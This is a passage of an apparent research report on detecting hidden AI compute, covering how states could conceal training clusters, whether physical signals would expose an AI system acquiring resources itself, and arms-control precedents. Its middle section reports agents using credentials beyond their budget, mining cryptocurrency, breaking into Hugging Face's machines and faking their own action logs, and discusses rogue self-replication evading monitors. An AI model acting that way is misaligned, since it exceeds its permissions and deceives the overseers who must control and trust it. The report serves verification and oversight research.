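A cluster could be hidden at a site that already uses a lot of power, since the site has a substation and an explanation for its high electricity use. One of the world's largest aluminum smelters, in Bahrain, draws 1.6 GW according to Epoch AI, so a 40 MW cluster would add only 2.5%. At roughly 14 MWh per ton of aluminum, the cluster would use as much electricity as making 70 tons a day. As with a power plant, an outsider comparing the smelter's output with its power use probably wouldn't know its efficiency well enough to notice the difference.

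The cluster would be easier to find through its other needs. A smelter has no use for rows of server coolers or a fast data connection, and its workers would see the servers arrive. A company would have to keep those workers quiet. A state would find that easier, especially at a military base, where the staff already have security clearances and foreign inspectors have no access.

Some military sites also have their own power. Scher and Thiergart note that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. A reactor needs no pipeline or fuel trucks, so it avoids the main weakness of gas or diesel generation. But most naval reactors are in ships and submarines, which rival states watch closely. Keeping a vessel in port for months to power a cluster would take it out of service and might attract attention.

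Scher and Thiergart advise against putting AI data centers in sensitive military facilities, because it would make later verification much harder. If a state did so anyway, its partner could at least ask why. A refusal to allow any form of inspection would be informative but not proof, since states have many other reasons to keep inspectors off a base.

Building underground hides the roof and the coolers, but the site must still release its heat. Wasil and colleagues raise the possibility that the evader could pump it into a river or lake. Removing 39 MW of heat by warming the water 5°C would mean discharging about 1.9 cubic meters of water per second. That would raise the average temperature of a river flowing at 1,000 cubic meters per second by only about 0.01°C, so an investigator would have to look near the outlet.

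Building an underground site would be more conspicuous. If the racks and their equipment needed 9,000 square meters of floor under a five-meter ceiling, the builder would have to remove 45,000 cubic meters of rock, or several thousand truckloads. Using an old mine or tunnel would avoid much of this digging, but the site would still need power, cooling and ventilation. A company would have little reason to spend this much when it could rent an ordinary warehouse, but a state might.

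### Renting computing power

Renting computing power avoids nearly all the evidence from construction, electricity and chip purchases, because someone else has already built a legitimate data center. It also costs a small fraction of what building a cluster would. At an assumed $2 an hour, the 35 million H100-hours for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost $70 million.

A cloud provider would notice a new customer who took 16,000 H100s for 90 days. The customer could instead spread the work over several providers through different companies. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of splitting bank deposits to stay below a reporting limit. Seferis and Fist argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably recognize it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś and colleagues (2025), predicts that detection will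 be difficult unless providers share information. It also says that work on identity checks and workload monitoring is too slow to keep up.

A provider can see how its own customers' machines behave and which addresses they communicate with. If a run were split evenly among ten providers, none of them would see anything unusual in the size of its share. A regulator who could combine their records would see ten customers starting at about the same time and exchanging data, perhaps with the same people paying. But providers are reluctant to share customer data with competitors, and a regulator in one country may have no power over a provider in another.

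Leasing space for one's own servers leaves less information. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) describes data centers where several companies, sometimes both American and Chinese, rent racks in one building and share its power, cooling and network connections. The landlord knows how much electricity a tenant uses but may not know what its servers do. But the tenant still has to obtain the chips, so the purchase records remain.

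Intermediaries can hide a customer's name, but each one has to be paid, and payments leave records. Wasil and colleagues suggest requiring banks to flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware, a requirement that could also cover rentals. They point to a bribery case in which one bank's suspicious activity report led to several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. Identity checks are also spreading. According to Astral Codex Ten, US rules from January 2026 require chipmakers selling certain chips to China to show that their customers check the identities of their own customers. However, a state-owned provider working with the evader could falsify these checks.

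### Buying early and running slowly

A government that expects a treaty could stockpile chips before anyone starts counting them. It could buy them legally, or through the smuggling networks that already supply China, and then leave some off its first declaration. The stockpile loses value as newer chips appear and earns nothing while in storage, but published improvements in training methods make old chips more useful.

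The most specific estimate, from Plan A, is that a competent Chinese effort that began a year before a deal could obtain 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. This figure is taken from a commenter's quotation of Plan A on *Additional research for Plan A*. The AI Futures Project says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

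Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the planners expect to trace 98.5% of existing chips. They calculate that a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but this depends on forecasts of AI development that nobody can test yet. Breaking a FLOP limit would be much quicker. The world had 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5% of them, or 330,000, could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about six weeks.

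The main evidence of a stockpile would be old sales and customs records, which might show a surge of imports in the year before a deal. The buyer could say that any undeclared chips had broken or been resold, so governments should start keeping better records before they agree on any limits.

The last way to hide a large run is to train more slowly on fewer chips. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over two years instead of 90 days needs about 4,000 H100s in 16-bit format, drawing less than 5 MW. They would fit in one modest building, so the developer would avoid the wasted computing and extra staff of a distributed run.

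Patience is expensive while the field is moving quickly, since a later run can overtake a slow one. Rahman uses a simple formula for the longest run worth attempting:

longest useful run = 1 ÷ (growth rate of hardware + growth rate of software + growth rate of spending)

With recent growth rates, the formula gives a limit of about 4.5 months, half of Epoch AI's nine months. Rahman assumes that under a strict treaty, hardware would improve by 6% a year and software by 50%, while spending would grow by 3%, which raises the limit to about two years. A treaty that slowed AI development would therefore make slow, small runs more attractive, but it would also give whistleblowers and inspectors two years to expose the project instead of three months.

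### The routes compared

The table covers each method separately, but an evader can combine them. For example, a state might buy chips early and run them slowly at a few military sites.

| Route | Signal it weakens | Cost to the evader | Trace that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many modest sites | Satellite images, grid requests, rules for large loads | Perhaps 30–80% more computing at 20 sites, and far more at thousands | Larger chip purchases, more staff and suppliers |
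| Phones and computers | Chip tracking, data center searches | Severe losses from slow connections and small memories | Hundreds of millions of device owners |
| Factories and military bases | Electricity use, building permits | Lost production or military capacity | Server deliveries, new coolers, refused inspections |
| Underground sites | Satellite and thermal images | Excavation, ventilation, harder cooling | Removed rock, warm water, power supply |
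| On-site power | Utility meters, grid requests | Generators and fuel, or use of a reactor | Fuel deliveries, air permits, visible equipment |
| Renting through intermediaries | Construction, electricity and chip purchase records | Rental fees, dependence on outsiders | Payments, account records, network traffic |
| Stockpiling chips early | Chip registries that start later | Money tied up in aging chips | Old sales and customs records, undeclared chips |
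| Running slowly on fewer chips | Nearly all signals of size | A later and probably outdated model | A longer period in which someone may talk or inspect |

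## Would physical signals expose an AI system acquiring resources on its own?

A company or state that wants a hidden cluster must first obtain chips, but an AI system already runs on chips in a building with power and cooling. The system could gain more computing power in three ways, and only the third creates new physical demand.

| Route | New physical demand | Main records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|---|
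| Using more of the compute it already runs on | None | Job logs, chip readings, internal budgets | The developer |
| Renting or stealing compute elsewhere | None, unless rentals grow enough that providers build more | Bills, payments, account checks, network traffic | Cloud providers, their customers, banks |
| Having people or companies buy chips, land and power | New servers, buildings and grid connections | Contracts, permits, interconnection requests | The buyer, suppliers, utilities, local authorities |

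### The hardware needed to run many copies

The number of chips needed depends mostly on whether the copies share them. A trillion-weight model takes up about 1,000 GB and an H100 has 80 GB of memory, so a copy needs at least 13 chips. Using 16 (two standard servers) would leave room for the text the model is working on. Those servers can handle many tasks at once, so "a thousand copies" could mean a thousand sets of weights, or a few sets shared by a thousand agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps using software tools.

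For agents that share hardware, caseymilkweed estimates in *Compute as People* that half an hour on an H100 does an hour of expert human work, on tasks that models can already do. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* gives a higher estimate of the work done per chip. It compares the tokens (word fragments) that OpenAI's models process with those a person processes while reading, thinking and writing, and arrives at about 7 million "digital workers". Fighter's World, summarizing the estimate in *How Many Digital Workers Could Future AI Deploy?*, reports that it is based on about 480,000 H100s, which works out to 0.07 of a chip per worker.

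| Copies | 16 H100s each | Sharing, at 0.5 H100 each | Sharing, at 0.07 H100 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 160 chips, 0.2 MW | 16 chips, 0.02 MW | 16 chips, 0.02 MW |
| 1,000 | 16,000 chips, 19 MW | 500 chips, 0.6 MW | 80 chips, 0.1 MW |
| 100,000 | 1.6 million chips, 1.9 GW | 50,000 chips, 60 MW | 7,000 chips, 8 MW |

These figures assume 1.2 kW per chip, without cooling. As a rough check, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's fleet at 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW per H100 equivalent. A hundred thousand separate copies would have needed nearly that whole fleet, while 100,000 agents sharing hardware would have needed 0.4% to 3% of it. The estimates for shared hardware are very rough, and agents that reason at greater length would need more chips.

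The share could shrink as models become more efficient. An older forecast, AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, projects that by the end of 2027 a leading company will be able to run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human thinking speed with 6% of its compute. In that case, 100,000 unauthorized copies would use 0.6% of the company's compute, which is within the error of most of the accounting methods described earlier.

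Ten separate copies would need only five racks. A new data center built for the copies would need to hold about 500 separate copies to reach 10 MW, which is roughly the smallest size that satellites have recognized in a test. If the agents shared hardware, reaching that size would take 17,000 to 120,000 of them.

An AI system that rents its chips doesn't need a new data center at any of these sizes. Even 50,000 H100s would be only 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Most of that stock is outside the leading laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. The *AI 2027 Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario, describes about 100,000 rogue AIs operating by November 2026. There is no public evidence of anything on that scale, but grid data and satellite images couldn't have ruled it out. If the rogue AIs shared hardware, they would have drawn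 8 to 60 MW across existing data centers and looked like ordinary customers.

Money is probably a tighter limit than electricity. *Athanor* (2026), an experiment in automated AI research, reports a median on-demand rental price of $3.49 an hour for the kind of GPU it used. At that price, renting 50,000 GPUs would cost about $4.2 million a day.

METR (2024), an organization that evaluates AI systems, found no decisive barrier to rogue AI agents multiplying into the thousands or millions. It calculated that agents with 5% of the market for business email scams would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At $300 million a year, they could continuously rent about 9,800 GPUs, which would draw about 12 MW. Banks and scam victims would be much more likely than a utility to notice such an operation.

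The agents would also have to copy the weights to each new place. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes a laboratory test in which an agent copied a 119 GB model onto machines it had broken into. At one gigabit per second, that takes 16 minutes, while a trillion-weight model would take over two hours. A developer that monitors large outgoing transfers might notice its best model being copied out, but there would be no such transfer if the model's weights were already public.

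### What agents have taken so far

In the best-documented cases, agents took far less than this, and people detected it through software. *RSIGym* (2026) tested how well agents could improve other models on a fixed budget. Shortly after one run began, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 found credentials that let it call models outside its budget, and it made 15 successful requests worth about $0.06. A monitoring agent tracking its actions and spending in real time reported this, and the researchers stopped the run. An electricity meter would not have revealed the requests, since $0.06 would rent a GPU for only about a minute.

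*Let It Flow* (2025) describes a more serious case at the Chinese company Alibaba. An agent called ROME used some of the GPUs assigned to its training to mine cryptocurrency, although none of its tasks called for this. The developers found out after Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker. They then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and saw that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

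The developers regard the mining as a side effect of training. It is still worrying because, as Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) notes, cryptocurrency would let an agent pay for things and even set up a business. Electricity use played no part in the discovery, and it may not have changed much, since training already keeps the same chips busy.

The largest documented case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored.

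The agents gained access to the internet and to a sandbox (an isolated workspace) that a customer had rented from Modal, a cloud company. They also ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines, according to OpenAI's technical report. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* calls this a clear instance of unauthorized resource acquisition. The label is fair, but the agents mainly used the outside machines to reach and pass on data, so the incident is weaker evidence of how an AI system would gather computing power to run more copies of itself.

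| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A security tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff decided that the test didn't need to stop |
| July 4–5 | An internal software server failed under the agents' heavy use | OpenAI found a break-in, took the server offline and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face had found intruders in its systems | It cut off their access and contacted Modal |
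| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual account activity at OpenAI | OpenAI began an investigation |
| July 20 | Credentials and other details matched Hugging Face's findings | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and began containing them |

OpenAI made the connection nine days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's machines, and 23 days after the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. The warnings were all digital, and even the server failure came from too many requests rather than a power or cooling problem.

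Some agents also faked part of the log of their own actions. METR found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases it found were all small tests, but it couldn't rule out subtler tampering.

The best argument for using physical signals to detect an AI system taking more of its developer's compute is probably that they can give the developer a record the AI can't edit. A power meter on each row of racks, connected to a network the AI can't reach, could show that supposedly idle chips were working, though not what they were working on.

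Even accurate job logs may not reveal hidden work. In the *Athanor* experiment, jobs occupied the GPUs for 93% of the available hours, but the GPUs were computing for only about 75%. Jobs spent part of the difference starting up or waiting for their slowest piece to finish. A developer could look for hidden work by comparing the logs with the chips' own readings, but a small amount might look like ordinary inefficiency.

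### Hijacked cloud accounts

Criminals have stolen cloud computing for years, usually by obtaining a customer's password or access key. Google examined 50 recently compromised machines on its cloud in 2021 and found that intruders had used 86% of them to mine cryptocurrency. In 58% of cases, the mining software was in place within 22 seconds of the break-in, too fast for a person to intervene.

Customers often notice misuse of their accounts through an unexpected bill or an automatic spending alert. Providers look for traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining and for sudden orders in regions where a customer has never worked. They also limit how many AI chips a new account can start.

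Sometimes a third party notices first. METR reports that OpenAI's agents could run code in the Modal customer's sandbox from July 9. They lost this access about four days later, after Hugging Face contacted Modal.

Fraud can go on for much longer when the account holder is the thief. US prosecutors said that a Nebraska man obtained more than $3.5 million worth of computing from two cloud companies between January and August 2021 by registering accounts under several names and companies and putting off the providers' questions about unpaid bills. At $3.49 per GPU per hour, that sum would rent about 200 GPUs for the whole period. Those GPUs could run a dozen separate copies of a trillion-weight model, or 400 to 3,000 agents sharing hardware.

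How quickly a customer notices depends on its usual bill. Sixteen GPUs cost about $1,340 a day, which a startup that normally spends $500 would probably notice within days, while a company that spends $1 million a day might not notice at all. Miners tend to be conspicuous because they grab as much as they can before losing the account, but an AI system might be more patient.

Utilities have found many illegal cryptocurrency mines from their electricity use, but that works only when miners run their own machines. Miners who steal cloud computing run their work in data centers, where high electricity use is normal.

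Ilya Sutskever, who cofounded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the next AI agents to go rogue will try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves, according to MindStudio's *Ilya Sutskever Warns Rogue AI Agents Could Hijack Neocloud GPUs*. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, and he thinks their security is weak. A complete takeover would be obvious because paying customers would lose their machines. If agents used only idle chips, the site's power use would rise, just as it would if the company found a new customer.

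### Identity checks by cloud providers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud providers verify their customers and record how much compute each one uses, much as banks verify customers and keep records to prevent money laundering. The identity checks would mainly affect an AI system that tries to open its own account, because an intruder in a stolen account benefits from the check the real customer already passed. Providers already have billing information and basic data on how customers use the hardware, which Heim, Fist and colleagues think would probably be enough to estimate a customer's compute and recognize a large training run. After an incident, the records would also help investigators trace the activity to a person or company.

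The United States still appears to have no general requirement in force that cloud providers check the identities of foreign customers. An executive order from January 2021 directed the Commerce Department to create one, and Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reports on foreigners who train powerful models. Commerce proposed detailed rules in January 2024 but hadn't finalized them when President Trump revoked the 2023 order a year later, leaving the 2021 order in place. Recent export controls give some chip sellers and cloud companies reasons to find out who their customers are, but those controls are aimed at China, not at AI systems acting alone.

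Even a strict check shows only who opened an account, and someone else may decide what runs on it. An AI system could pass by paying someone to lend their name or by working through a properly registered company. Heim and colleagues suggest extending the checks to domestic customers whose computing reaches the scale of leading AI models, but 16 chips running one copy would fall far below that. Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with looser rules. In its earlier analysis, METR also concluded that agents without legal standing would have many ways to obtain GPUs.

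Some developers would like to remove people from these transactions. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which agents bid for computing and pay with cryptocurrency they have earned, so they could keep themselves running without a human handling the money. Providers would list their hardware on a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and software would manage the payments. Investigators could follow the payments on the ledger, but a payment address doesn't show whether its owner is a person or an AI system.

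### When AI directs a company's purchases

An AI system that got people to buy hardware for it would leave the same physical evidence as a covert developer. A 60 MW cluster for 100,000 agents would need a grid connection, building permits and about $2.3 billion, at Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt. But the records would name a real company with an ordinary reason to build.

A cloud company might let an AI system forecast demand, choose sites and draft purchase orders, with managers approving nearly everything. The utility would receive a normal interconnection request from a customer with good credit, and Nvidia would receive a normal order. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so the whole project would be about 0.2% of one year's spending. An investigator could easily find the building and still have no reason to suspect anything.

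It is also hard to say when such a purchase becomes unauthorized. If the directors knowingly let the AI decide how much to buy, it hasn't taken anything without permission, although the directors may have been reckless. If the AI exaggerated its forecasts to get more chips, the managers' approval means much less. The company would file the same permits and order the same transformers in either case, so those records wouldn't show which had happened.

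An auditor could learn more inside the company, by asking how often managers reject the AI's advice and comparing its forecasts with the work the new chips end up doing. The auditor would usually have time for this while the company waited for its grid connection. Chips that served no customer or approved project would be a weak warning sign at first, since cloud companies often build ahead of demand.

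## What does arms control teach about finding hidden facilities?

Governments have searched for each other's secret weapons plants since the 1940s, and their record is probably the best guide to whether one state could find another's hidden AI cluster. Most well-documented cases concern uranium enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 from 0.7% in natural uranium to about 90% for a bomb. Like AI training, enrichment takes specialized machines, electricity and time, and the same machines can do permitted or forbidden work.

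### Reading the Soviet grid from a photograph

In August 1958, the CIA analyst Charles Reeves studied a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the control room for the Urals electricity grid. A diagram on the wall showed the region's power stations, transmission lines and substations, but a censor had taped over the names and meters. Several Soviet nuclear plants were in the Urals, and a plant's output of bomb material was proportional to the electricity it used.

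In *The Decryption of a Picture*, Lowenhaupt describes how his colleague Reeves worked out the diagram. CIA economists were trying to estimate how much electricity the enrichment plants used by subtracting ordinary industry's use from regional totals, but Reeves traced the power lines instead. He recognized a hydroelectric station near Perm from the way its lines connected, then worked outward, matching the symbols for generators with the numbers that British visitors had seen at two other stations. A Soviet book said a new line "to Sverdlovsk" was 102 miles long. Reeves measured that distance from the power station where the line began and arrived at Verkh Neyvinsk, the site of an enrichment plant.

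The work took about eight months and drew on 103 references in Soviet newspapers and journals, as well as prisoners' reports and photographs from balloons. In April 1959, Reeves estimated the plant's power supply at 1,000 MW, plus or minus 15%. A U-2 spy plane photographed the site that July, and the pictures showed his estimate was only about 10% too high.

This was a remarkable result, but the CIA already knew where the plant was and what it made. The plant also used about 23 times as much power as a 39 MW AI cluster, and Reeves's margin of error was nearly four times the cluster's power use. He found that an unidentified complex farther north used up to 100 MW, but he couldn't tell from this figure that the complex made and stored nuclear weapons.

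Finding the sites was harder. The Soviet government built its nuclear cities in dense forest and left them off maps, according to a CIA history. CIA's *Mission to Birch Woods* describes a 1949 proposal to search by flying a bomber from Iran across the Urals and ditching it beside an aircraft carrier in the Barents Sea. The Secretary of State refused permission. Satellites have since made that kind of search routine.

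American intelligence officers also tried to track the Soviet nuclear program through its supplies. The program needed calcium to make uranium metal, and a chemical works at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany produced it. According to a declassified CIA account, the officers wanted to know how much calcium the works would make, to what specifications, and where it would go, as well as how much ordinary German industry used. An investigator following chips or transformers also has to subtract ordinary demand from total supply, and the result is more reliable when ordinary demand is small.

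### How centrifuges weakened the power signal

The Verkh Neyvinsk plant used gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily. Each stage increases the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by a factor of at most 1.004, according to Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008), in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*. Weapons-grade uranium has a ratio about 1,260 times that of natural uranium, so the minimum number of stages is:

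ln(1,260) ÷ ln(1.004) ≈ 1,800

Diffusion plants were therefore enormous. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, employed some 12,000 people, covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit (Kemp, *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, 2014, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, 2025).

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall. It separates far more at each stage than diffusion does, so even first-generation machines need only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade. Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* gives electricity use as about 2,500 kWh per SWU for diffusion and 50 kWh for modern centrifuges, a 50-fold difference.

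The plant that Reeves studied, now in the city of Novouralsk, went through this change. NTI's *Urals Electrochemical Combine (Uekhk)* gives its capacity at the end of the Cold War as almost 12 million SWU a year. In the table, the missing figures for the Urals plant are calculated from the World Nuclear Association's rates. The last row comes from Habib's *Estimation of the Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant* (2007).

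| Plant | Enrichment per year | Average power |
|---|---|---|
| Urals plant in 1959, with diffusion | About 3 million SWU | About 900 MW |
| Urals plant around 1990, with centrifuges | Almost 12 million SWU | About 70 MW |
| Small plant with 1,000 Pakistani-designed centrifuges | 5,000 SWU | 0.2 MW |

The calculated figures are rough, since Soviet equipment may have been less efficient. But *Understanding Russia's Uranium Enrichment Complex* (Bukharin, 2004) reports a similar change across all four Soviet enrichment plants, whose electricity use fell about tenfold while their capacity doubled or tripled. An analyst who saw only the electricity figures could have concluded that the Soviet Union was cutting production. Soviet engineers also put their first industrial centrifuges inside an existing diffusion building, so there was no new building for a spy plane to photograph.

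Centrifuges made secrecy easier partly by making a small plant practical. The small centrifuge plant in the table could make 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year, roughly enough for one bomb. It would cover about 500 square meters and use as much electricity as 170 American homes. A diffusion plant doing the same amount of enrichment work would in theory draw an average of only 1.4 MW, but it would need at least 1,800 stages.

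Close-range sensors could help confirm a suspicion about a particular building, but their range is too short for searching a country. Habib calculates that the magnetic field from 1,000 unshielded centrifuge motors would be detectable 1 to 2 km away. With a 10 mm aluminum casing around each motor, the range falls to 150 meters at most. Wood and colleagues say that escaping gas is detectable within a few kilometers.

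AI training hasn't yet had a change like this. Wood and colleagues estimate that a typical centrifuge plant uses 160 watts per square meter, about the same as a restaurant, while a diffusion plant uses 10,000. A 39 MW cluster whose racks cover 3,000 square meters uses about 13,000 watts per square meter, so its heat is much more like a diffusion plant's. The power needed for a given AI capability is falling, but newer chips use more power per square meter.

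### Iraq's undeclared plants

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. Before 1991, its inspectors mostly checked material and sites that governments had declared, so they missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program.

In November 1990, inspectors made a routine check of Iraq's highly enriched uranium. Iraqi officials later admitted that they had planned to divert all of it to a weapon after that visit, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. An accurate count of the uranium would not have revealed the plan.

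Iraq was also building enrichment plants that it had never declared. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to disclose its nuclear program. Iraq's declaration of April 27, 1991 listed 23 buildings at its main research center but omitted the enrichment plants at Tarmiya and Sharqat, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

Tarmiya should have been relatively easy to notice because it used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large electromagnets. FAS's *Uranium Production* explains that the United States had abandoned calutrons because they used so much electricity, but Iraq chose them because they were simple and it could buy the magnet material without running into export controls. Yet an account published by the IAEA says that the agency had only press speculation to go on. National intelligence services knew a little more, and their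 tips led inspectors to look first for centrifuges. The tips were incomplete but not wrong, because Iraq did also have a small centrifuge program. Similarly, an investigator who expects a secret AI project to use the latest chips could overlook a large cluster of old ones.

Inspectors made more progress once they could visit undeclared sites at short notice. According to an IAEA report on the inspection of June and July 1991, Iraqi authorities refused inspectors access at Abu Ghraib and Falluja and moved equipment that the chief inspector had ordered them to leave in place. The inspectors photographed the removal, and the pictures strengthened their suspicion that Iraq was hiding enrichment equipment.

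After Iraq admitted to building calutrons, inspectors visited the factories that had made the parts. According to a 1991 UN report, the factories' production capacity matched the amount of equipment Iraq had declared. A monitor could likewise compare a chip factory's output with the chips that owners have registered. Both comparisons depend on knowing about every factory.

According to PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, experience in Iraq, South Africa and North Korea led to the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA approved in 1997. Countries that adopt it must report on much more of their nuclear industry, including uranium mines and factories that make centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium. But each country has to agree to the protocol, and the IAEA still needs a reason to choose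 one building over another.

An AI agreement that allowed inspections only at declared data centers would repeat the IAEA's earlier mistake, however accurate its compute accounting.

### Natanz and Fordow

Iran began its centrifuge program in secret, with blueprints and parts that it received in 1987 from a network run by the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan. Outsiders revealed the program in August 2002, by which time, according to Wood and colleagues, it had been secret for more than 15 years. Habib credits an Iranian opposition group with identifying the site at Natanz, and argues that analysts could not have found it in satellite images without such a tip.

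The discovery came late in Iran's centrifuge program, but well before the plant was running. When Iran confirmed in February 2003 that it was building two centrifuge plants, it had done only small tests with uranium gas. It didn't test its first complete group of 164 linked centrifuges until April 2006, partly because it had suspended the work during negotiations. Governments therefore had more than three years to respond, although they didn't persuade Iran to stop.

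Iran's second secret plant, Fordow, was inside a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about it in September 2009, days before the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced they knew of it. American officials said intelligence agencies had been watching the site for years. Inspectors who visited in October found the plant in an advanced stage of construction, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed. At 200 watts each, these would draw only 0.6 MW, so watching for a rise in electricity use would have been a poor way to find them.

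AI developers work much faster. xAI brought a large data center online in 122 days, and a training run could take another 90. If investigators discovered a hidden AI project at the start of construction, they might have seven months before it finished a model, compared with the years they had at Natanz. A project that used an existing building could finish sooner.

### Three inspections or seven?

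In 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to banning all nuclear tests but disagreed about how to investigate ambiguous evidence. Seismometers at the time could detect underground explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so the United States wanted the right to send inspectors to the sites of some unexplained tremors.

In negotiations over nuclear testing, Moscow offered three inspections a year. Washington and London had reduced their demand from about twenty to seven by April 1963, according to a letter from President Kennedy and Prime Minister Macmillan reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The two sides had also misunderstood each other's numbers. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Kennedy explained that the American negotiator remembered mentioning eight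 to ten inspections, while Khrushchev thought the negotiator had offered two to four.

Neither number, three or seven, came from a calculation of how many inspections would be enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes both as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government could accept. Officials within Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections were necessary, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

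The chance of inspecting the site of a secret test depended on the number of unexplained tremors as well as the number of inspections. If one unexplained tremor in a year is a secret test and inspectors choose sites at random, their chance of visiting the right one is the number of inspections divided by the number of unexplained tremors. The table uses hypothetical numbers of tremors.

| Unexplained tremors a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
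|---|---|---|
| 70 | 4% | 10% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |

With 70 unexplained tremors, even seven inspections would usually miss the test. Reducing the number of unexplained tremors to 10 with better seismometers would help more than the four extra inspections. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that the two governments exchanged technical information about seismic stations at ten meetings in January 1963, including a Soviet list of 73 existing stations. Moscow ended the meetings without an agreement.

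The treaty they signed later that year banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater, but not underground tests, which would have required inspections. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, the US government believed that a country could conceal underground explosions below five kilotons, though recent advances in seismology had led some people to question whether inspections were necessary.

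The same arithmetic applies to AI. Parshall gives two estimates of how many American commercial buildings have a suspiciously large, steady load, 14 and about 7,100. If one of those buildings held a hidden cluster, seven random inspections would find it half the time under the first estimate and 0.1% of the time under the second. Negotiators should know which estimate is closer before they agree on a number of inspections.

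### Forbidden work in ordinary laboratories

Biological weapons facilities are harder to find because the equipment for making the weapons also makes vaccines and medicines. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons but has no inspection system, and then expanded its weapons program through Biopreparat, an ostensibly civilian network of laboratories and factories that employed tens of thousands of people.

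In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and learned much more when the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected from Biopreparat in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the biological weapons program in 1992. Outsiders had known that many of its buildings existed, but couldn't tell from seeing them what people were doing inside.

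*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) explains why governments can control some technologies with civilian uses but not others. The explanation rests on how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, and how widely armies and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need more access when the two uses look alike, and that access exposes more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. Vaynman and Volpe applied this framework to 24 military technologies.

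| | Narrow range of uses | Used almost everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognize** | Long-range missiles: few barriers to agreement | Warships and aircraft: agreements possible with limited inspections |
| **Military use looks like civilian use** | Nuclear technology: intensive inspections often acceptable | Drones and cyber weapons: almost no agreements |

AI chips seem similar to drones and cyber weapons, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run a chatbot for customers, and companies in most industries use them. However, a monitor looking only for very large training runs could ignore most chip owners. Relatively few organizations own data centers large enough for those runs, so AI inspections would be more like nuclear ones, at least until smaller clusters could train the forbidden models.

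Inspectors have also never fully solved the problem of civilian nuclear plants being switched to weapons production. Wood and colleagues explain that the operator of a centrifuge plant making reactor fuel could begin producing weapons-grade uranium within days. The World Nuclear Association estimates that enriching a year's fuel for one large reactor takes about 140,000 separative work units (SWU). By Habib's figures, enriching enough uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000 SWU, less than 4% as much. A 90-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need an even smaller share of Colossus 2, about 1.5%, and the operator could switch the chips to it almost immediately.

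### Safeguards and treaties between rivals

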